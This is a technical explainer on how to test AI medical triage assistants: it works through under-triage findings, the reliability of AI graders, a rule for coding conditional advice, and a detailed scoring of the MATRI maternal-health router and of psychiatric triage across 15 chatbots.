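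The replication also doesn't rule out under-triage by ChatGPT Health. The product wasn't available where the researchers work, so they tested other models through programming interfaces, and they used only the plain version of each vignette, one of 16 variations. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain versions. Much of the original 51.6% under-triage rate therefore came from variations that the replication didn't run.

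Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication, but they had already faced much the same objection in peer review. A reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and mapping its answers to the four levels afterwards. In the published review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they chose the forced format because it makes results reproducible and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. They confirmed that they had not tried other prompts, and added a limitation saying that open-ended replies might contain more hedging. They also argued that tidy vignettes probably make the chatbot look better than it would with real patients. According to Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

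Their point about reproducibility is fair, given the trouble with AI graders. But testers should choose the format based on how the assistant works. If a router outputs a label that software then acts on, as MATRI's does, a test that asks for a label measures what the router does in use. If patients read prose replies, the tester has to assign a label to each reply.

The test result also depends on the instructions given to the model with the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction that asked the models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient must be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the rewritten vignettes was 90.0%, compared with 86.7% when it was asked only for a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 81.7%. Each vignette was run only once, so the exact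 size of these differences is uncertain, but a tester should use the same instructions that the live assistant will have.

### Checking the AI graders

Coding thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model instead. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, told both to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency advice, and averaged the results. Both models were among the six tested, so each graded some of its own replies. The graders disagreed on 11.5% of the replies to prompts in patients' wording.

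The graders disagreed much more than that average suggests on the replies that matter most. The two graders read the same six replies to the symptoms-only DKA vignette in its original wording. One grader coded a single reply as emergency advice, and the other coded five. A tester using only one of these graders would have reported a recall of either 17% or 83%.

A physician who co-authored the paper checked 24 replies without seeing the graders' codes. The researchers chose many of these replies because they were hard, and the two graders agreed on only 13. The physician gave a usable code to 23, matching at least one grader on 14 and both on four.

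The question was partly responsible for the graders' poor result. The physician seems to have mixed up what the reply recommended with what it should have recommended. In a second pass over 15 contested replies, the researchers asked the two questions separately. The physician now agreed with at least one grader about what the reply literally recommended on all 15, and with both on ten. The physician's own answer about what the patient should do fell within the original study's acceptable range on only six. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the reference labels, which better graders would not fix. The physician also judged 20 of the 23 replies safe, but one physician and 23 hand-picked replies are too few to establish that the models' advice is safe in general, and the researchers do not claim that it is.

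Hua and colleagues did a larger check for their own test, CARE-Bench, in which GPT-5.5 coded every reply. Two reviewers independently coded 120 replies. One agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% and the other on 85%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 90%. On whether a reply recommended urgent care, the two agreed with GPT-5.5 on 99% and 95%. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, but neither reviewer agreed with it more often on replies from OpenAI's models than on the rest.

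Agreement over a whole sample is still only weak evidence that the few replies that determine recall are coded correctly. A set like MATRI's has only 90 cases that need care, so two people can read every reply to them. An AI grader could then code the replies to the other 60 cases, and a person could check every reply it codes as an escalation.

### When the right answer is a question

Many replies don't commit to a single action. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a keyword search on their 720 prose replies to patients' wording. In 60% of the replies, a more urgent step depended on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. These counts are rough, but they suggest that a test which stops after one reply often scores the start of a conversation as though it were the final advice.

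CARE-Bench gives requests for more information their own label. Hua and colleagues built it from 500 cases, most of them based on real exchanges between patients and clinicians. GPT-5.5 split each case into one to three stages, with the patient revealing more at each, for a total of 1,059 stages. Human reviewers checked the cases it flagged. At each stage, a model sees everything the patient has written so far and replies freely. The reply is then labelled as one of four types: more information needed, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent care, or urgent care. Urgent care covers both "today" and "now", so telling a patient with an emergency to be seen today would count as correct here, though graders coded it as a miss on the ChatGPT Health scale. It also means CARE-Bench can't measure the gap between immediate and same-day cases.

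Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages they had set aside. They ran each stage once with only the patient's text, and once with a short instruction to be brief and safe, ask questions only when necessary and put any urgent advice first. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels. Scores ranged from 31 to 50 out of 100 without the instruction and from 47 to 63 with it.

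The models did worst at stages where the patient hadn't yet said enough. The 11 models gave 814 replies at the 74 such stages. Only 19.0% of these were labelled "more information needed" without the instruction, and 33.5% with it. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a professional (338 of the 814 replies with the instruction). By contrast, the models recommended urgent care at about three quarters of the stages that called for it. With the instruction, accuracy on the public part of the test was 58.4% over all stages but 73.9% at the last stage of each case, when the patient had given all the information.

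Part of the 33.5% figure reflects the coding rule. If a reply recommends professional care and also asks questions, GPT-5.5 codes only the care recommendation. A reply that suggested booking an appointment and then asked the right question would therefore count as a failure to ask. The share of replies containing a useful question was probably higher. The figure does show how seldom the models waited until they knew enough before advising a visit.

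The researchers also cut off replies at 300 tokens (about 225 words), which they estimate may have hidden the correct advice in up to 9% of replies. A tester should let the reply run to the length patients will see.

### How existing rules treat conditional advice

Fraile Navarro and colleagues told their graders to code the primary recommendation. Hua and colleagues told theirs to code the strongest action that applies now, and to ignore warnings about symptoms the patient doesn't have. Under the second rule, a reply that recommends both resting at home and going to hospital immediately gets full credit for recommending hospital. This favours recall, because the reply gets that credit even though a patient might follow the easier advice.

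*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Physicians coded the clearest recommendation that the chatbot tied to the symptoms in the question. They used a separate category for replies that covered the condition without advice on when or where to get care.

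On the study's 50 questions that needed emergency care, under-triage was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The share of replies with an acceptable level of urgency was 84%, 72% and 62% respectively, which leaves 8%, 12% and 16% unaccounted for. No reply can be too urgent for an emergency, so these replies presumably either gave no clear recommendation or fell into the study's separate category for severe under-triage. A patient in an emergency who gets no recommendation may well stay at home, so a tester computing recall should count such a reply as a miss.

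The physicians ignored any advice that depended on symptoms not present in the question. Their rule therefore treats a symptom the patient has ruled out the same as one she hasn't mentioned, although she may have the unmentioned one. A warning to go to hospital if there is any bleeding may already apply, whereas a warning to go if the bleeding gets worse is about the future. The patient knows whether she is bleeding, but the assistant and the person coding the reply don't.

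### A rule for coding replies

The rule below is based on all three studies, with an added flag for advice that depends on something the patient hasn't mentioned. Coders should see the patient's message and the reply but not the reference label, and should ignore whether the advice is good.

1. List each action that the reply recommends for the patient's present situation. Advice with a condition attached belongs on the list if the message shows that the condition is met.
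2. Leave out warnings about what might happen later and about symptoms that the patient has said she doesn't have.
3. If the advice depends on something the patient could check now but hasn't mentioned, leave it off the list and flag the reply as a conditional escalation.
4. Code the most urgent action on the list as "now", "today" or "not urgent". Advice to see a doctor with no time given is "not urgent" unless the wording makes it plain that the patient shouldn't wait.
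5. If the list contains conflicting levels of urgency for the same situation, keep the most urgent and flag the reply as mixed.
6. If the reply asks a question whose answer could change the urgency, flag that too. It doesn't change the code.

Replies coded "now" or "today" count as escalations. The tester should report recall twice, first counting conditional escalations as misses and then counting them as caught. Suppose a chatbot is given 20 emergency-now cases and responds with a plain escalation in 12, a conditional escalation in five and neither in three. Its recall is 60% by the first count and 85% by the second. The true benefit to patients lies between the two, depending on how many would read the condition, see that it applied to them and act on it.

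The strict count should be the main result reported. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised trial in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but much less accurate advice when real people supplied the information, partly because they misread its first answer. Someone who is frightened or faint may not work through a long list of conditions.

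If the live assistant can hold a conversation, the test should continue after a reply that is flagged for asking a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the assistant can ask questions and every system under test gets the same facts. The tester would then code the reply that follows. If an assistant gets only one message, as in Noora's service, the tester has to code the first reply as it is.

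Here is the rule applied to the reply about dizziness:

| Part of the reply | How the rule treats it |
|---|---|
| Sit or lie down, don't drive, sip water | On the list, not urgent |
| Call an ambulance if the dizziness is new or severe, or comes with chest pain, trouble speaking or other listed symptoms | Off the list, because the user hasn't said; flag as a conditional escalation |
| Common causes if none of these signs is present | Not an action |
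| Questions about spinning, food and drink, slurred speech and walking | Flag as a question |

The reply's code is "not urgent", with two flags. In a single-message test, the reply is therefore a pass-through by the strict count and an escalation by the lenient one. Hua and colleagues think the right response to this message was a targeted question with a brief safety warning. The reply contained both, but it put the questions at the end, where a dizzy person might never reach them.

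The code depends on the user's message as well as the reply. If the user had written that they were dizzy and having trouble speaking, they would have met the reply's condition for calling an ambulance. The coder would then have moved that advice onto the list and coded the same reply as "now".

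## Scoring a router step by step: a maternal health assistant in India

MATRI runs on askNivi, a WhatsApp service that had enrolled 201,813 women in Assam by August 2025 (Rawat, 2026, *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India*). Jha and colleagues have published MATRI's routing rules, cut-offs and most of its test counts. That is enough to score the router at each level of urgency and to calculate how often it told same-day patients to get care the same day, which they don't report.

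### How the router sorts a message

MATRI checks every message before writing an answer, and checks most of them again afterwards:

1. Software works out the patient's stage (pregnant, recently delivered, or asking about a newborn), and a language model translates the message into English if necessary.
2. The router searches the message for text patterns that signal explicit danger. "Heavy bleeding", "can't breathe" and "seeing spots" count as emergency-now. "Fewer kicks" or a wound with pus counts as same-day.
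3. If no pattern matches, the router compares the English text with a bank of 22 descriptions of emergencies and scores how close the nearest one is. A score of 0.50 or more means emergency-now, a score from 0.30 up to 0.50 means same-day, and anything lower passes through.
4. Unless the message is already emergency-now, the language model writes an answer based on passages from health guidelines. It has to put a label on the first line, which can be one of three kinds of emergency, same-day, or pass. The software reads the label and removes it before the patient sees the answer.

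Steps 2 and 3 make up the pre-answer check, and the label in step 4 is the post-answer check. If either check detects a medical emergency, the patient gets only a fixed, expert-written message telling her to seek emergency care immediately. If the result is same-day, she gets a message about seeking care that day, followed by the ordinary answer.

The score in step 3 is a cosine similarity. A small model called an encoder turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $m$ is the list for the patient's message and $d$ the list for one of the descriptions, then

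$$\text{similarity} = \frac{m \cdot d}{\lVert m \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The router needs this step because patients don't always use the words in the patterns. None of the haemorrhage patterns that Jha and colleagues list would match "Bleeding heavily since morning", because they require "heavy bleeding", soaked pads or the word "hemorrhage". Comparing meanings can still catch it. But the level depends only on how close the message is to the nearest description, regardless of which description that is. A same-day result therefore means "somewhat like an emergency", and a message about a sore breast and a fever may not be close to any of the 22 descriptions.

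The patient's final level is the higher of the two checks' results, so the post-answer check can raise her urgency but never lower it. If the pre-answer check returns same-day and the language model then writes an emergency label, she gets the emergency message. If the model writes "pass", the same-day result stands. An overcautious result from either check therefore goes uncorrected.

### The model behind the results

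Jha and colleagues ran their offline tests with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model last updated in April 2024. They had chosen it over two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, because experts preferred its answers. That comparison didn't test how well each model labelled urgency.

OpenAI has since retired the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 23 October 2026, and by November OpenAI had removed it from the list of models awaiting shutdown. The latest version of the MATRI paper is dated 30 November, by which time readers could no longer repeat the test through OpenAI's standard service.

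The results below therefore come from a system built on an old model and are a poor guide to what current models can do. A newer model would probably follow the labelling instruction more reliably, but it could also be more or less cautious, and only rerunning the test would show which. OpenAI advises customers who change models to run representative requests on both and compare the results. For a triage router, those requests should include every labelled emergency.

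### The two-way table

Of the 150 patient profiles, 45 are emergency-now cases, 45 are same-day cases and 60 need no urgent care. Each profile has one message in each of English, Hindi and Assamese, for a total of 450 messages. Jha and colleagues ran each message through both checks and compared the final level with the experts' label.

The scoring treats the three kinds of emergency (medical, mental health and domestic violence) as a single level. A suicidal woman should get the number of a crisis line, but if the router sent her the message about medical emergencies, her case would still count as a recognised emergency. A tester could check for this error by reading the replies to the few cases where the kind of emergency matters.

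If emergency-now and same-day cases share a row, the results are:

| Reference label | Escalated | Passed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed care now or that day | 239 | 31 | 270 |
| Needed no urgent care | 24 | 156 | 180 |
| Total | 263 | 187 | 450 |

The three main measures follow directly:

$$\text{escalation recall} = \frac{239}{270} = 88.5\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{239}{263} = 90.9\%$$

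$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{24}{180} = 13.3\%$$

The router's precision of 90.9% is high partly because 60% of the 450 test messages came from patients who needed care. Escalating every message would give a precision of 60%, so that is the baseline for judging the router. Its precision would be much lower in a service where only a few messages in a hundred need care.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a test on a single set of 150 messages. The router escalated 78 of the 90 cases that needed care and 9 of the other 60, giving a recall of 86.7%, a precision of 89.7% and a false-alarm rate of 15.0%. The newer figures are slightly better on all three measures, but this isn't good evidence that the router improved, because on a set of 150 messages the difference comes to one or two cases in each row.

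### Splitting the recall by urgency

Jha and colleagues call the 88.5% "emergency recall", but half of the 270 cases needed care the same day rather than immediately. The router escalated 131 of the 135 emergency-now cases (97.0%) and 108 of the 135 same-day cases (80.0%), a severity gap of 17 percentage points. It did not escalate 31 of the 270 cases, and 27 of those were same-day cases.

The gap was almost the same in the March version, where the router escalated 43 of 45 emergency-now cases (95.6%) and 35 of 45 same-day cases (77.8%). Besides possible errors in the labels, the router's design may explain some of the gap.

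Recall also differed by language. It was 91.1% in English, 88.9% in Hindi and 85.6% in Assamese. The router escalated all 45 emergency-now cases in English, but missed one in Hindi and three in Assamese. All three sets describe the same 150 patients, so the Assamese cases can't have been medically harder. The translation into English may have lost something, or the Assamese messages may have been vaguer. It could also be chance, because only five care-needing cases separate the English result from the Assamese one. (Reusing the patients also means that 450 messages are weaker evidence than 450 unrelated cases would be.)

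### Scoring the exact level

The router classified 14 of the emergency-now cases as same-day: five in English, six in Hindi and three in Assamese. The final level is the higher of the two checks' results, so neither check can have classified these cases as immediate emergencies.

Taking the 14 away from the 131 escalated cases leaves 117 that got the right level. Exact-level recall for emergency-now cases is therefore 117 of 135, or 86.7%. In English, the router escalated all 45 emergency-now cases but gave the right level to 40. The "100% recall" for English doesn't show that the other five women, one in nine, got advice that was too slow.

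The paper doesn't give exact-level recall for same-day cases, but it can be derived. Jha and colleagues report a three-level accuracy of 66.4%, which is the share of all 450 messages that got exactly the right level. That must be 299 messages, because 298 would round to 66.2% and 300 to 66.7%. Of those 299, 156 were correct pass-throughs and 117 were emergency-now cases at the right level. The remainder must be same-day cases:

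$$299 - 156 - 117 = 26$$

By this derivation, the router told only 26 of 135 same-day patients to get care that day, an exact-level recall of about 19%. The same subtraction works for each language separately:

| | English | Hindi | Assamese | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level accuracy | 68.7% | 66.0% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Messages given the right level | 103 | 99 | 97 | 299 |
| Less correct pass-throughs | 52 | 53 | 51 | 156 |
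| Less emergency-now cases at the right level | 40 | 38 | 39 | 117 |
| Same-day cases at the right level | 11 | 8 | 7 | 26 |

The figures for the three languages add up to the pooled figure, which rules out a rounding error. The 26 is still a derived figure, and it could be wrong if it rests on a misreading of what "three-level accuracy" includes. But the result is so low in all three languages that one or two miscounted cases wouldn't change the conclusion.

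The router escalated 108 same-day cases, so 82 of them must have received some level other than same-day. The only other level that counts as an escalation is emergency-now. With these derived figures (marked with an asterisk), the full table is:

| Reference label | Told to get care now | Told to get care today | Passed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-now | 117 | 14 | 4 | 135 |
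| Same-day | 82* | 26* | 27 | 135 |
| No urgent care | 24 across both columns | | 156 | 180 |

The router passed same-day cases through about as often as it labelled them correctly, and it labelled them as emergencies three times as often.

Another possible reading of the 82 is that the scoring script recorded some of the post-answer escalations only as "escalated", without a level. Those would count as errors for same-day cases even if the patient got sensible advice. This seems less likely, because "same-day" is one of the labels that the language model can write and the software accepts. Jha and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the nine counts.

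### Why same-day cases may have moved up

If the 82 patients were told to get emergency care, the language model's instructions are one likely cause. Jha and colleagues write that the model must use the medical emergency label if certain danger signs appear in the patient's message or in the guideline passages retrieved for the answer. These signs include severe pain, severe swelling and fever with a rash. They describe no matching rule for when to use the "same-day" label.

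Including retrieved passages could easily raise the assigned urgency. Suppose a woman writes that her breast is red and she has a fever. The software retrieves a guideline passage on breast infections, which ends by listing danger signs that need emergency care. The woman has reported none of these signs, but they appear in the retrieved evidence, so a model that follows the instruction literally would label her case an emergency. Reading the 82 replies alongside the retrieved passages would show how often this happened.

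When advice is too urgent, the patient rushes to emergency care unnecessarily and doesn't get the ordinary answer that would have followed a same-day message. Such advice is still safer than none, and a tester who cares only about missed patients might accept it.

The same-day level also added very little to the router's accuracy. If MATRI had no same-day level and labelled every escalated case as immediate, it would get the 26 correct same-day labels wrong and the 14 downgraded emergencies right. Its three-level accuracy would fall from 299 to 287 of 450, or 63.8%. Including the level therefore produced 12 more correct labels overall, but 14 women with immediate emergencies were labelled as able to wait until later in the day. Whether the level is worth keeping depends on how much worse a delayed emergency is than an unnecessary rush, but most clinicians would probably want it to perform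 better first.

Precision for each level can only be given as a range, because the levels the router gave to the 24 false alarms aren't published. The router told at least 199 patients (117 plus 82) to get care now, and at most 223 if all the false alarms were at that level, so between 52% and 59% of them were emergency-now cases. It told between 40 and 64 patients to get care that day, and between 41% and 65% of them were same-day cases. The overall precision of 90.9% is much higher because an escalation counts as correct if the patient needed care at either level.

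### Which check caught the patients

Of the 263 escalations, 103 came from the pre-answer check and 160 came from the post-answer check, which caught messages that the pre-answer check had passed. The proportions were similar in all three languages.

Testing only the pre-answer check would give a recall far below the 88.5% for the whole router. The check escalated 103 cases. Its recall would be 38% (103 of 270) if all of them needed care and 29% (79 of 270) if they included all 24 false alarms, so the true figure is within that range.

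This mistake is easy to make because the pre-answer check is the part that looks like a router. *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot*, a plain-language account by Xu, Jha and Gottron, describes how that check sends risky messages to expert-written templates, but leaves out the check that runs after the answer. An engineer asked to "test the triage" might well test only the pre-answer check. The March version of the paper explains that this check uses simple methods to deal with clear cases quickly and that nobody expected it to be perfect, so its low recall isn't a flaw in itself.

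The split does show how much the router depends on the language model. About 61% of escalations came from labels that GPT-4-Turbo wrote, so replacing the model could change most of the router's results even if the patterns and cut-offs stayed the same. The test configuration allowed the model 60 seconds and up to three retries to reply. If a live service gets no reply, the pre-answer check is the only protection left, and a tester should find out what the patient then sees.

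The emergency labels also depend partly on the post-answer check. If the 82 same-day cases did move up to emergency-now, the router gave that label at least 199 times. The pre-answer check made only 103 escalations of any kind, so at least 96 of the emergency labels went to patients it had not escalated.

It is less clear which part of the pre-answer check triggers the escalations. Jha and colleagues' pseudocode applies the text patterns to the original message, and the example patterns quoted above are in English. Yet the check escalated 36 messages in Assamese, the same number as in English, and 31 in Hindi. Either the software also has patterns in the other languages, or most of these escalations come from the comparison with the 22 descriptions, which uses the English translation. The answer would matter to a developer deciding whether to write more patterns or adjust the cut-offs. One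 extra column in the test log would be enough to record which step triggered each escalation.

### The minimum table to publish

Two reporting guidelines cover most of what a reader needs to judge such a test. The first is for studies of how accurately AI systems detect medical conditions. More than 240 people helped develop it, according to *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025). The items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* include a table of the system's results against the reference labels, the mix of severity among the cases, the uncertainty of each estimate, and the cut-offs, with the reasons for them and whether the researchers set them in advance. For MATRI, that means explaining the cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.30.

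In the second guideline, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to identify the model, explain how they developed the prompts, give the dates of the queries and define the reference standard. They had reviewed 137 earlier studies. Most gave too little information to identify the model and chatbot under test, and fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date or the number of prompts. The model's name and the date belong next to the results because models can be retired, as GPT-4-Turbo was.

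Both guidelines require a results table, but neither prevents researchers from merging urgency levels, and a two-way table like the one above would arguably satisfy both. Researchers testing triage should go further and publish the count for every combination of reference label and reply. When a paper gives only percentages, readers have to work out the counts themselves, as with the 26 same-day cases, and sometimes they can't. The counts should be separate for each language, because pooling them would hide the three Assamese emergencies that the router missed.

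The table below does this for MATRI. A note beside it should name the model and date, list the cut-offs, explain how the testers settled disputed labels, and say how many separate patients the messages describe. The row for patients who needed no urgent care should have three numbers, like the two rows above it, but only the total escalated is available. The same-day figures for "now" and "today" are derived.

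| | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-now cases: told now / told today / passed through | 40 / 5 / 0 | 38 / 6 / 1 | 39 / 3 / 3 |
| Same-day cases: told now / told today / passed through | 26 / 11 / 8 | 28 / 8 / 9 | 28 / 7 / 10 |
| No urgent care: escalated at either level / passed through | 8 / 52 | 7 / 53 | 9 / 51 |
| Escalations from the pre-answer check / post-answer check | 36 / 54 | 31 / 56 | 36 / 50 |

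## Why recall is higher for immediate emergencies than for same-day cases

MATRI's router escalated 97.0% of emergency-now cases and 80.0% of same-day cases. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous symptoms that patients describe incompletely. This explanation may well be right, but they didn't test it, and other causes could produce the same gap. Four of them are worth separating because each would need a different fix.

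| Possible cause | What a tester could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day cases lie next to the boundary between escalating and passing through | Compare how often the router rates each kind of case at least one level too low | The two rates are similar |
| Emergency-now messages contain explicit danger words | Rewrite those messages in everyday words, keeping the facts | Recall for emergency-now cases falls |
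| Clinicians are less certain about same-day labels | Have several clinicians relabel the cases, and score the unanimous ones separately | Same-day recall is higher on the unanimous cases |
| The cut-off for escalating is too high | Lower it on a set of tuning cases | Same-day recall rises a lot for few extra false alarms |

Several of these causes can operate in the same router.

### Missing by one level or by two

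Same-day ratings count as escalations, so a router misses an emergency-now case only if it rates the case two levels too low. An error of one level is enough to miss a same-day case.

MATRI's published counts allow a comparison without this advantage. The router rated 18 of 135 emergency-now cases (13.3%) too low, 14 as same-day and four as needing no urgent care. It rated 27 of 135 same-day cases (20.0%) too low. The difference is about 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for escalation recall. In each language, it is two to four patients out of 45, which could easily be chance. Most of MATRI's severity gap therefore seems to arise because emergency-now cases rated as same-day still count as escalated.

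### A model with a single cut-off

A simple statistical model shows how this works. Suppose a router gives each message a score for how severe it seems and escalates every message that scores above a cut-off. Messages with the same reference label get different scores, partly because some patients describe their symptoms more clearly than others. Assume that the scores at each level follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for messages needing no urgent care, 2 for same-day cases and 3 for emergency-now cases. If the cut-off is $c$, the share of messages escalated at a level with mean $\mu$ is

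$$P(\text{escalated}) = \Phi(\mu - c)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With a cut-off of 1.1, the results are close to MATRI's:

| Reference label | Mean score | Mean minus cut-off | Escalated in the model | Escalated by MATRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No urgent care | 0 | −1.1 | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Same-day | 2 | 0.9 | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Emergency-now | 3 | 1.9 | 97.1% | 97.0% |

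Recall is lower for same-day cases because their average score is closer to the cut-off, not because the model has a special weakness on them. Their scores are spread just as widely as those of immediate emergencies, so more of them fall below the cut-off. The size of the gap also depends on where the cut-off is. At 1.5, the model escalates 93% of immediate emergencies and 69% of same-day cases, a gap of 24 percentage points.

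The close fit illustrates this explanation but doesn't prove it, because you can match almost any three rates by adjusting three numbers, here the cut-off and the two higher means. MATRI also has no single severity score, since it combines text patterns, a similarity score and a label written by a language model.

A better check is whether the model predicts a result it wasn't adjusted to fit. Adding an upper cut-off of 1.9, above which the router tells the patient to get care now, gives emergency-now cases an exact-level recall of 86%, about the same as MATRI's. With that cut-off, the model implies that the router told 54% of same-day patients to get care now and 28% to get it that day, compared with derived figures of 61% and 19% for MATRI. Two cut-offs close together on one scale would therefore explain much of why same-day patients were more likely to be sent for emergency care than for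 same-day care. The danger signs in retrieved guideline passages might explain the rest.

The model also implies that about five of MATRI's 24 false alarms were advice to get care immediately and the other 19 were advice to get it the same day. Jha and colleagues could check this against their records.

A router with a real blind spot could have nearly the same three rates. Suppose 19% of same-day messages scored like routine questions and the other 81% scored like emergencies. With the cut-off at 1.1, this router would escalate 81% of same-day cases, and its rates for the other two levels would match the first model's. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would show the difference between the two routers. Same-day recall would rise to 93% in the first but only 86% in the second, because many messages in the blind spot would still score too low. False alarms would rise equally in both. A developer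 who found the second pattern should read the missed messages and fix how the router handles whatever they have in common, since moving the cut-off would do little to catch them.

### Danger words

MATRI's text patterns cover six categories of immediate emergency and four of same-day problem. The same-day patterns for reduced fetal movement match phrases such as "fewer kicks" and "decreased fetal movement". None of the published patterns would match "Baby moving less than usual", which Jha and colleagues give as an example of a same-day message. The next step may also miss it, because it compares messages only with descriptions of emergencies.

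The router can miss an emergency even when the message uses explicit words. To avoid reacting to messages such as "no heavy bleeding", the software checks the 50 characters before each match for words such as "no", "not" and "without", and ignores the match if it finds one. By that description, it would also ignore the match in "Could not sleep, heavy bleeding since 3". A later step might still catch that message, but a tester should include a few like it.

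The test of ChatGPT Health provides the clearest evidence that familiar signs make emergencies easier to recognise. In the supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues separate "classic" emergencies from "evolving" ones, where the urgency depends on how the illness is progressing. The chatbot chose the emergency room every time for classic emergencies, such as stroke, but only about half the time for the two evolving ones, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. All of these conditions had the same reference label, so the label alone can't explain the difference.

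In its explanations for the asthma cases, the chatbot often mentioned that a well-known danger sign was absent. Several included the observation that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Test results didn't reliably help either, as under-triage was 56% for emergency vignettes that included measurements and 47% for those with only symptoms, though that difference is small enough to be chance. In some explanations, the chatbot described normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring. However, a chatbot's stated reason may not be what determined its answer.

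This comparison doesn't show whether recall is higher because the messages contain alarming words or because the cases are more obviously serious. Someone with a torn aorta may be more obviously ill than someone whose asthma is getting worse, and would then be easier to recognise even for a router that didn't rely on particular words. A tester could check by writing each emergency profile as two messages with the same facts, for example one with "heavy bleeding" and the other with "I have soaked through five cloths since morning". A large drop in recall on the plainly worded versions would mean that the router depends on the wording. The tester should do the same with same-day messages, to check whether plain wording lowers recall for them by a similar amount.

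### Doubt about the labels

When a reference label is one level too urgent, a correct routing decision can count as a miss for same-day cases but not for immediate emergencies. If clinicians mislabel a same-day case as "emergency-now" and the router sends the patient to care that day, the case still counts as a success in escalation recall. If they mislabel a routine case as "same-day" and the router correctly does not escalate it, the case counts as a miss.

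A few such labels could explain much of MATRI's gap. Suppose four of the 45 same-day profiles described patients who didn't need care that day, and the router passed their messages through in all three languages. Removing those 12 messages would raise same-day recall from 80% to 88% (108 of 123) and cut the severity gap to about 9 points. The cases would have to be relabelled to find out whether this happened.

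Some of MATRI's boundaries look uncertain. The March version of the paper lists being unable to feel the baby move as a sign of a crisis, but the published patterns put "baby not moving" at the same-day level. Noora's clinicians, as described earlier, treat reduced movement later in pregnancy as an emergency. A disagreement in that direction would make missed same-day cases more serious, because some of the patients would have needed care immediately, but it wouldn't explain why those cases were missed.

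Emergency labels can be doubtful too. Asthma accounts for most of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that the physician who checked their results didn't agree that the asthma case was an emergency. Only one physician disputed the label, which three others had set, but the disagreement shows that recall can depend heavily on a single disputed case.

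### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* has the most detailed results by level of urgency. Each chatbot answered each of the 112 cases once, and six requests failed, leaving 1,674 answers. The chatbots had the definitions of all four levels and couldn't ask questions. The level closest to same-day care is "urgent", which means care within 24 to 48 hours.

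| Level the case was written for | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency: immediately | 94.4% | – | 5.5% |
| Urgent: within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Intermediate: within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Routine: self-care or an existing appointment | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and about 95% of all errors were off by a single level. Nine chatbots did worse on the 28 intermediate cases than random guessing, which would have got about a quarter of them right, and four of those nine got none right.

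The remaining 23 errors were all emergencies that chatbots rated as urgent. These errors came from nine of the 28 emergency cases, and two chatbots, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of them. Seven chatbots made none of these errors. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a developer couldn't have used those ratings to find the errors.

The chatbots' explanations often mention that a familiar danger sign is absent, as ChatGPT Health's asthma replies did. Seven of the 15 chatbots under-triaged a person with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe without supervision. They tended to point out that the person had no suicide plan or psychosis. Five under-triaged a person with dementia and sudden severe confusion who was refusing food, fluids and essential medication. The researchers found this pattern in 20 of the 23 misses, where the danger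 came from steady deterioration or an inability to look after oneself. The other three misses came from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, which also made most of the rest. Llama 4 Maverick chose "within 24 to 48 hours" for a person who had tried to force a way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife. In another case, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 recommended immediate hospital care in their written advice but chose the urgent label.

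The results don't seem to depend much on the instructions. In a second run, the researchers removed the definitions and asked for one sentence of advice, which another model assigned to a level of urgency. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies and gave the right level for 29.8% of intermediate cases. Random variation between attempts doesn't explain the errors either. When 13 of the chatbots answered the same messages three times, all three answers agreed in 91% of cases. Taking the majority answer raised exact-level recall for emergencies only from 94.3% to 94.9%.

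Nearly all the chatbots came out between March 2025 and March 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Comparisons of older and newer models from the same companies show no clear trend. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, while recognition of emergencies fell by 3.6 points, or one case in 28.

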